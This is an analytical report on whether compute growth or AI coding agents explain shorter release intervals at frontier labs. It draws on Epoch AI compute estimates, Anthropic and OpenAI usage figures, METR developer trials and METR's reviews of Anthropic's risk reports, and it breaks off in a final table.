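Only a few companies can spend on this scale. Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading labs used at the end of 2025, for R&D and customers combined. It included rented chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

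| Lab | Median estimate | 90% range | Share of the five labs' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

The ranges for the first two overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Google and Meta are especially hard to estimate because they also use their chips for advertising and recommendations, and Google rents many of them to cloud customers.

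Together the five labs had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the world had around 16 million in operation, which would give the labs a 38% share. If new chips take six months to install instead of three, the world total was nearer 12 million and the labs' share was about half. OpenAI alone had between 10% and 15% of the world's compute.

A lab with enough money can rent chips from another lab much sooner than it could build a data centre. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. But a large stock of chips doesn't guarantee frequent releases. Meta had one and still went a long time between releases in 2025 and 2026.

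The leading labs' compute can't grow faster than the world's forever. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs that together start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing at those rates would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If compute is the main reason for shorter release intervals, the intervals should stop shrinking soon after the labs' compute growth slows.

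### How much of the new compute went to customers

Compute spending and release rates rose together. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Over two years, those rates amount to a 16-fold rise at Anthropic and a ninefold rise at OpenAI. By Segreto's count, Anthropic released flagship models 4 times as often in 2026 as in 2024, and OpenAI 2.9 times as often. At both labs, the release rate rose roughly in proportion to the square root of compute spending.

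The close match is weak evidence because the labs also gained experience and used coding agents more over the same years. The spending totals include compute that was not directly used to make new models. The table compares R&D compute with the compute labs used to serve customers.

| Lab and period | R&D | Serving customers | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
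| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The 2025 figures for OpenAI combine the $16 billion bill with Epoch AI's finding that the company divided its compute roughly evenly. For Anthropic, Epoch AI started from a reported 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue and assumed the other 60% of revenue was the cost of serving customers. It calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative.

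On these figures, OpenAI's compute spending rose by about $9 billion in 2025, and two-thirds of the increase went to serving customers. Spending on R&D compute rose by only about 60%. Because computing also became cheaper, that bought between two and three times as much R&D compute as in 2024. If OpenAI's largest experiments grew as fast as those in Barnett's data, it could run at most about 50% more of them than in 2024. Yet by Segreto's count, its release interval halved between 2024 and 2025. Extra R&D compute could have contributed to that, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

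The objection is weaker for Anthropic, which still used most of its compute for R&D in the first half of 2026. Its operations also brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of the year, so selling compute to customers helped pay for the compute for later models.

Compute growth also doesn't easily explain why frontier models began to improve faster in late 2024, because OpenAI's compute grew at the same rate in 2024 and 2025. The new reasoning methods are a better candidate, although labs needed a lot of compute to develop and apply them.

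The distinction between training compute and R&D compute is also central to a dispute over Anthropic's recent progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

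Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a lab with more productive researchers has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI agents. When labour and R&D compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth in progress (on a logarithmic scale) and compute for 45%. To double its pace, a lab would need about 3.5 times as much labour if its compute stayed the same, or twice as much if it also doubled its compute. Applying the 55% to METR's estimate would cut AI's share from 80% to 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half.

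The argument works only if Anthropic's R&D compute grew roughly as fast as its researchers' productivity. That is plausible, since its accounts show that total compute spending more than quadrupled in a year. But if the lab bought the extra chips because agents had given it more experiments to run, the effect of the extra compute can't be cleanly separated from the effect of the agents.

### What the accounts leave out

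Company accounts record how much a lab paid for compute each quarter, but not which model the compute was for, how long researchers waited for chips or how many projects ran side by side. Linking spending to release intervals requires those details. If a lab doubled its R&D compute, its accounts would look the same whether it ran twice as many projects or made each one twice as large.

Labs have records of their spending and compute use. METR saw some of Anthropic's, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public should be able to follow how labs allocate their compute, and published a first snapshot of its own allocation.

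EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in a single week, 13 to 20 July 2026, twice as much as safety work. At least part of the spending recorded as compute is therefore also spending on AI tools.

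## Lab records of AI tool use: the case for engineering tools

Researchers and engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI now give much of their daily work to coding agents, and both companies have published figures on how much. The figures are good evidence that agents speed up many tasks, but weaker evidence that agents caused the shorter release intervals, because the heaviest use began after the intervals had halved. Anthropic also estimated in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two.

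### How one model helps build the next

A lab's staff can use a new model before customers can. They run it in a harness that lets it edit files, start jobs and read the results. The model can write training code for its successor, run evaluations on early versions and find out why jobs fail. If the successor is better at this work, the model after it should take even less time to develop.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a routine software upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude tested one environment setting at a time, found that an obscure debugging flag was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days of work it would normally take.

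So many jobs were affected that most were presumably small experiments. A similar fault in a main training run would delay the model. Suppose a run needs 90 days of computing and stops five times because of faults. If people take two and a half days to find each fault, the run lasts 102.5 days. If an agent finds each one in two hours, the run lasts 90.4 days, about 12% less, though the agent would save no time on a run without faults.

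OpenAI has seen a similar change in repair work. Several teams have held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel where they now ask them instead. Nobody measured the time saved, but researchers who no longer wait for a colleague's help can probably start their next experiment sooner.

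This loop can shorten development only so far. In the earlier example, coding took up 40% of a ten-month project. If each new model doubles the speed of coding for the next project, successive projects take 10, 8, 7, 6.5 and 6.25 months. The savings shrink each time, and the total never falls below six months. To keep cutting development time, each model would also have to take over kinds of work its predecessor couldn't do.

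### Code and staff estimates at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines per engineer had stayed level from 2021 to 2024. They began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when it could work alone for longer.

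Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its method misses some of Claude's code and the rest includes files that no person wrote by hand. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. By contrast, Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

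Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's customer interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes may be very useful to customers, but they didn't shorten the wait for the next model by four years, because the company would not have delayed a release to make them.

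The AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. The volume of code is also growing well outside the AI labs. Anthropic notes that the code-hosting site GitHub recorded about one billion code changes in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the 2025 rate.

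Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with his analysis, examines what an eightfold rise in code implies. Engineers also plan, discuss and check their work. If every piece of code needs a fixed amount of this other work, and coding used to take up a fraction c of an engineer's time, the most that code output can rise is

1 / (1 − c)

An engineer who spent half the day coding could at most double their output, even if coding became instant. An eightfold rise would be possible only if coding had taken up at least 87.5% of the day. If it took up less, either Claude has sped up the other work too, or engineers now produce more code for each useful result. A commenter on Kwa's post describes the second case, saying they can test more product ideas in code than before but find good ones about as often.

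The gain in useful output could then be much smaller than eightfold. If extra code can partly replace other work, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, engineers divide their time as before and useful output rises by a factor of 8^c, where c is the share of their time spent coding. That factor is about 2.8 if coding took up half their time and 1.7 if it took up a quarter.

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 employees from across its research teams on how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimate should exclude extras like the 800 fixes.

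Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower, because people may overestimate how much AI helps them and may not have thought hard about the question. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic staff survey, including its sample size and framing. The gain is also relative to using no AI at all. Staff already had useful AI tools in 2025, so only part of a fourfold gain could explain why releases came faster in 2026 than the year before.

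Faster coding made human review a bottleneck at Anthropic, because engineers submitted more code. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can be merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. Staff also come up with more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so choosing among them may become the next bottleneck.

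### Agent use at OpenAI

OpenAI mainly measures how long its agents run. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. At the start of the year, the median researcher had used agents only modestly.

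eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure represents 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight-hour human workday. It does not mean that agents do three times as much research as people. One researcher may have several agents running at once, and each may start others, whose hours also count. OpenAI also reports a notable rise in the use of agents to monitor training and evaluation runs. An agent that watches a job overnight could add many hours to the total, even though a person would only have checked the job in the morning.

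OpenAI classified the agents' work using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January, most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of the text agents produced. A plan takes far fewer words than a program, so this measure understates how much planning agents do. But OpenAI also says people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

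Between January and July, agents' success rate generally rose across several levels of difficulty. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI doesn't report how long the interventions took. A short correction would preserve most of the time saved, but an agent that sat stuck until someone noticed could save very little.

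Anthropic's success rates look better partly because the tasks differ. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic had a Claude model judge the sessions, and counted a session as a success only if the user didn't have to correct the agent. Many of OpenAI's successful long tasks would fail that test, so the two companies' rates can't be compared directly, although both have improved.

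OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per active researcher in August. This measure is closer to what tools would have to change to shorten development. But the company has tracked it only since January 2025, and growth in compute may explain part of the rise. Some of that summer's experiments tested new security measures rather than ideas for better models. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its figures for code and experiments.

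In the same account, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such an intern could reduce the time it takes to build and test an idea, but people would still have to choose the idea and decide whether to use the result.

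### The share of research that Claude leads

The most widely repeated figure is that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. 新智元 gives the share as under 1% in February 2026, 12% in May, 22% in July and 26% in August, and presents the rise as the reason releases have become more frequent.

The figure comes from measurements that Anthropic published in September. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company rates each type of task on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without human intervention). Claude "leads" a task at AL4, meaning it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. By August, no measured work had reached AL5, but more than 90% had reached at least the level at which AI collaborates with people.

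To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail, of which 378 were the most specific. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

The index covers much more of the work than a count of code does, but it measures who does a task, not how long it takes. A small improvement can also move a task from "collaborates" to "leads", so if many tasks were just below that line in February, modest progress could produce a steep rise. Anthropic also drew the list from July's work, which may include tasks that staff took on only because agents had made them easy.

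Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how the index could relate to development time. If the tasks that Claude leads used to take up 26% of the schedule and it now does them instantly, the overall speed-up would be 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. The gain could be larger because agents also speed up tasks that they don't lead. It could be much smaller if people used to do the tasks that Claude now leads while a training run was in progress.

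### How much faster research has become overall

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models as of 15 July, estimates how much AI speeds up the company's research overall. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company considers its research significantly faster than it would be without AI, but doesn't believe it is twice as fast.

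Anthropic made this estimate to check whether it had reached a safety threshold. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the definition as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", caused by the automation of AI research. The company treats a doubling as an early warning that much faster progress could follow. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic was "less confident" than before that it was still below the threshold.

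The estimate is compatible with the staff survey. If agents made some tasks four times as fast and left the others unchanged, the whole project would be less than twice as fast if those tasks had originally taken less than two-thirds of the time. Training runs and waiting for results could easily take up the rest.

Anthropic's release record is harder to reconcile with tools as the main cause of shorter intervals. By Segreto's count, the company's average interval fell from 116 days in 2024 to 29 in the first part of 2026. If the number of models in progress had stayed the same, doubling the speed of development would have cut the average only to 58 days. The stricter count of Opus and Fable models gave an average of 40 days, still well below 58. But agents may have helped in another way, by letting the same staff work on more models at once.

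Anthropic may have underestimated the speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes METR's own estimate of a doubled pace as developing AI systems twice as quickly, but that estimate concerns how fast the models' abilities improve, not development time. A lab can improve its models twice as fast without halving the time it takes to develop each one, for example by making each release a larger step.

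Research staff are also still hard to replace. In one internal test, the unreleased Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The company thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

### Whether the timing fits

If agents were the main reason release intervals shortened, the intervals should have fallen after labs began using agents heavily. The table compares the labs' accounts with Segreto's averages, which end in mid-July 2026.

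| Year | Use of AI tools | Anthropic's average release interval | OpenAI's average release interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude writes a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code; lines per engineer are no higher than in 2021 | 116 days | 103 days |
| 2025 | Anthropic launches Claude Code in February; lines per engineer begin to rise | 55 days | 52 days |
| 2026 | Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May; OpenAI's agents run for longer than its researchers work from June | 29 days | 35 days |

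This explanation fits OpenAI poorly. Its release interval halved between 2024 and 2025, yet its median researcher still used agents only modestly at the start of 2026. Agents overtook people in total working time only a few weeks before Segreto's count ended. Heavy use by a few engineers could have had an effect earlier, especially if they worked on whatever was delaying a release. Other parts of the harness, such as automatic tests, may also have improved in 2025, but OpenAI's figures cover mainly agents.

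Anthropic's record fits the engineering-tools explanation better, since its engineers began merging more code in the same year that the interval between its releases halved. But Claude led less than 1% of the company's research and development in February 2026, so AI was mostly assisting people when the interval first fell. According to Lorica, METR similarly thought that other factors probably contributed more than AI assistance to the acceleration of late 2025.

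Agents could become a much larger cause of shorter release intervals from late 2026. A model released in July may have started pretraining the previous winter, when agents did far less. METR (2026) notes that gains in AI research show up in capability scores only once a lab has built them into a model. The sharp rise in agent use since June would therefore mostly affect models released later.

### What caused the jump to Mythos

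Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was a much larger advance than Anthropic's usual releases. On the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the Opus models stayed close to the existing trend, while Mythos was several months ahead of it. If Claude had already been speeding up Anthropic's research a great deal, the effect should have appeared in Mythos.

Anthropic doesn't think AI assistance caused the jump, according to thezvi's account of the August Risk Report. To conclude this, a lab has to estimate how much of the gain came from its human researchers and how much from extra training compute. METR cites Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its tests, as an example of such an analysis. Mythos-class models are larger than Opus models, so extra compute plausibly explains part of the jump.

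thezvi finds it hard to square the trend with how much AI now seems to help researchers. He suggests that progress may be getting harder to make, though he isn't convinced that this accounts for the difference. If he is right, better tools could be keeping progress on its existing path, and a lab without them would have fallen behind. That benefit would not appear as an acceleration.

Anthropic also estimated how much more productive its staff would have to become to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the company's conclusion that this would take about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood takes this to mean about a 40-fold gain and disagrees strongly. It guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast.

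The disagreement changes what the staff survey implies. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to staff productivity raised to a power α. A doubling at 40-fold productivity makes α about 0.19, and a doubling at fivefold makes it about 0.43. A fourfold gain then has these effects:

| Productivity gain needed to double progress | α | Speed-up from a fourfold gain | Anthropic's 116-day interval would become |
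|---|---|---|---|
| 40-fold (Anthropic) | 0.19 | 1.3 | 89 days |
| Fivefold (Redwood Research) | 0.43 | 1.8 | 64 days |

The last column assumes that the lab keeps the same number of models in progress and makes steps of the same size. The interval fell by 87 days, to 29. Tools would account for 27 days of that fall under Anthropic's estimate and 52, or about 60%, under Redwood's, so neither estimate explains all of it. The table also assumes that the fourfold gain is accurate, although Anthropic thinks that figure overstated the real gain in March. Tools have improved since then, and a larger gain by the end of 2026 would produce a greater speed-up.

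### Records that would measure development time

Development can even take longer when activity increases. Suppose a team tests 30 ideas before it settles on a design for its next model. Each test takes a week and the team has enough chips to run ten at once, so the stage takes three weeks. Agents then make tests so easy to prepare that the team tries 60 ideas. Experiments per researcher double, and the team may end up with a better model, but the stage takes six weeks unless the lab adds chips.

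The most direct evidence would be a list of dates for every model a lab has worked on, including those it abandoned or kept internal. It would give the start of work, the start and end of pretraining, the end of post-training, the first staff access and the release. The list would show how long each model took to develop, how many models were in progress at once, and whether a shorter release interval came from a quicker project or from an update to an existing base model.

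A second record would divide the time spent on each stage into computing, human work and waiting. It would show whether labs saved time mainly on engineers' work, which would suggest that tools were the cause, or on waits for chips, which would suggest that compute was. Labs probably have much of this information already, because the software that manages training jobs and code changes normally records when each one starts and finishes.

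Labs have recently begun to publish more about their results. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before post-training, and lower is better. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, followed on 4 December with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

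Unlike counts of code and agent hours, a curve of pretraining loss over time can show whether a lab's base models are improving faster. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, so a point release that reuses the previous version's base model has the same pretraining loss. It also can't show how long a base model took to build unless the lab adds the dates when work on it began and ended.

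## Experiments and outside reviews: how much AI tools speed up the work

Labs' records show how much their staff use AI tools, but not how long the same work would take without them. Experiments can estimate this by allowing AI for some tasks and not for others. They suggest that AI slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025 and has probably helped them more since. But nobody has measured how much sooner AI lets a lab finish a model.

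### METR's trials with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models.

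The researchers measured the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The result was +19%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for this using the developers' own forecasts.

The developers thought AI had made them faster. Beforehand they expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved 20%. If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI, they thought it had taken 80 minutes with AI, when it had taken 119. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

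Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues note that AI could still save a lot of time on new or unfamiliar code, which may be closer to what researchers write for experiments.

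When they could use AI, developers also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take, even though they took longer to finish. This supports Anthropic's own view that its eightfold rise in merged code overstates the gain in productivity.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

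| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a time saving, but both intervals include zero. A bigger problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

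A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on six out of ten equally long tasks and 50% on the other four. The true saving is 23%, but a trial without those four tasks would measure only 5%.

Time was also harder to record because some developers did other work while an agent ran. METR (2026) considers its estimates a likely lower bound and only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect had grown. It has since turned to other study designs, including experiments in which everyone does the same task.

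### Why people overestimate the speed-up

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median estimate for value was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question.

Speed can rise more than value because people take on extra work that AI makes easy. Suppose someone spends 90% of a week on their usual work and 10% building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks, so the person appears to be almost four times as fast. But the website may add little value if they would never have built it by hand.

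METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's staff surveys have made this mistake. The poll behind the company's fourfold estimate excluded such extra work, but staff could still have misjudged how long the rest would have taken without AI. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (119 ÷ 80). With the same error, staff would report a fourfold gain when the true gain was 2.7-fold, though there is no particular reason to expect the error to stay the same as tools improve.

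Other results from the survey are also reasons for caution. Respondents recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown among a different group of developers. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about that trial. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check the claims of two of them against public work, and both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not be typical.

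### Tests on a fixed task

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids some of these problems by giving everyone AI and the same task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

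That is a large gain for two models released four months apart, but it comes from a pilot on one task, chosen partly because success is easy to measure. The pilot compares two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. It also measures active human time, so the saving in calendar time could differ if people often had to wait for agents.

Anthropic gives each new model a similar task, but without a human partner. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

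The figure of 52 measures how much faster the code ran, not how much faster Anthropic's researchers work. Anthropic warns that it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't represent a real-world training speed-up. The comparison between models is more useful, since they all started from the same code.

METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, shows how much the starting point matters. The Decoder reports that contributors had made the program 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each 1% gain had taken about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, a fourfold speed-up would take around 2,200 hours, hundreds of times as long as the four to eight hours in Anthropic's test. METR calls the estimate very uncertain.

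METR then gave six AI models a highly optimised version of the program and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The models made only small contributions. Experts have also worked for years on a frontier lab's main training code, so it may be closer to this version than to Anthropic's starting code.

Newer models do better. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of its results on a limited-budget version of the speedrun. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reaches the same conclusion about current models, based on early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval.

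Work that passes an automatic check isn't always ready to use. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Someone at a lab would have to spend time repairing similar work before it could go into a model.

### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic has also tested how well Claude chooses research steps. It selected 129 moments from its researchers' work between January and March 2026 when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Claude models suggested a next step based only on the work up to that point. Another Claude model, which had access to the session's outcome, then judged whether the AI or the human had made the better choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

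These figures don't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly. At another 127 moments, when the human had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions as better only about 20% of the time. A judge that simply favoured Claude's answers would have produced a higher figure.

Together, the two results give a rough idea of when it would pay to follow Claude's choice every time. If researchers choose badly at a share d of moments, Claude's suggestion would be better at a share of

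0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

This exceeds 50% only if d is above about 68%. Researchers who are wrong less often than that would do better to treat Claude's suggestions as a second opinion. The advice could still shorten a project if it helped them abandon some detours earlier.

In a third test, Claude agents carried out a research project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured the result as

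share of gap closed = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is the weak supervisor's own performance and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.

If the two people worked 40 hours each, the agents used ten times as many hours. The agents made less progress per hour, but several could work at once and share their findings. Agents could therefore save a lab a great deal of calendar time on this kind of work.

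However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A lab would still have to find a version that worked at that scale before the research could improve a release. The project shows that agents can search quickly for a solution when they have a clear score, but not that they can speed up scaling it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's research

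Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied mainly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate its research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found several faults with this survey. It had only 16 respondents. The main question asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%.

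The wording may also have encouraged low answers. One heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Five people initially gave an answer above the lowest option, and Anthropic followed up to clarify their views. According to METR, one of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted the missing reply as a negative one in its summary.

METR nevertheless agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based this mostly on other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months of public use. It also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could replace researchers. Even a flawless survey about replacing researchers would therefore do little to explain why releases come more often.

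METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for a later assessment that addresses acceleration directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR is right that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

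This is a comparison with Anthropic's own past, not an experiment, so other changes could have affected the result. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Epoch AI's public scores also show less acceleration at Anthropic. METR also had data on unreleased models, but readers can't check how much difference that data made.

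Anthropic's own estimate of how much AI sped up research was closer to METR's than its public report suggested. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the August Risk Report put the speed-up just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research was therefore compatible with a figure very close to double.

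### From faster tasks to shorter release intervals

Faster coding doesn't always lead to more finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times, comparing companies that had just started using a tool with those that hadn't yet. Coding productivity rose, but software output didn't rise as much. With AI agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision.

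MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* similarly reports that developers with AI write much more code, but that their releases of new software don't increase as much. Most of these developers' companies probably don't train frontier models, but Anthropic also had a bottleneck in code review.

We don't know what share of a frontier lab's development time the faster tasks used to take up. The table uses Amdahl's law to show how much a task speed-up would shorten development for different values of that share. The first row uses the 1.8-times speed-up from METR's fixed-task pilot.

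| Task speed-up | Task was 10% of development time | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
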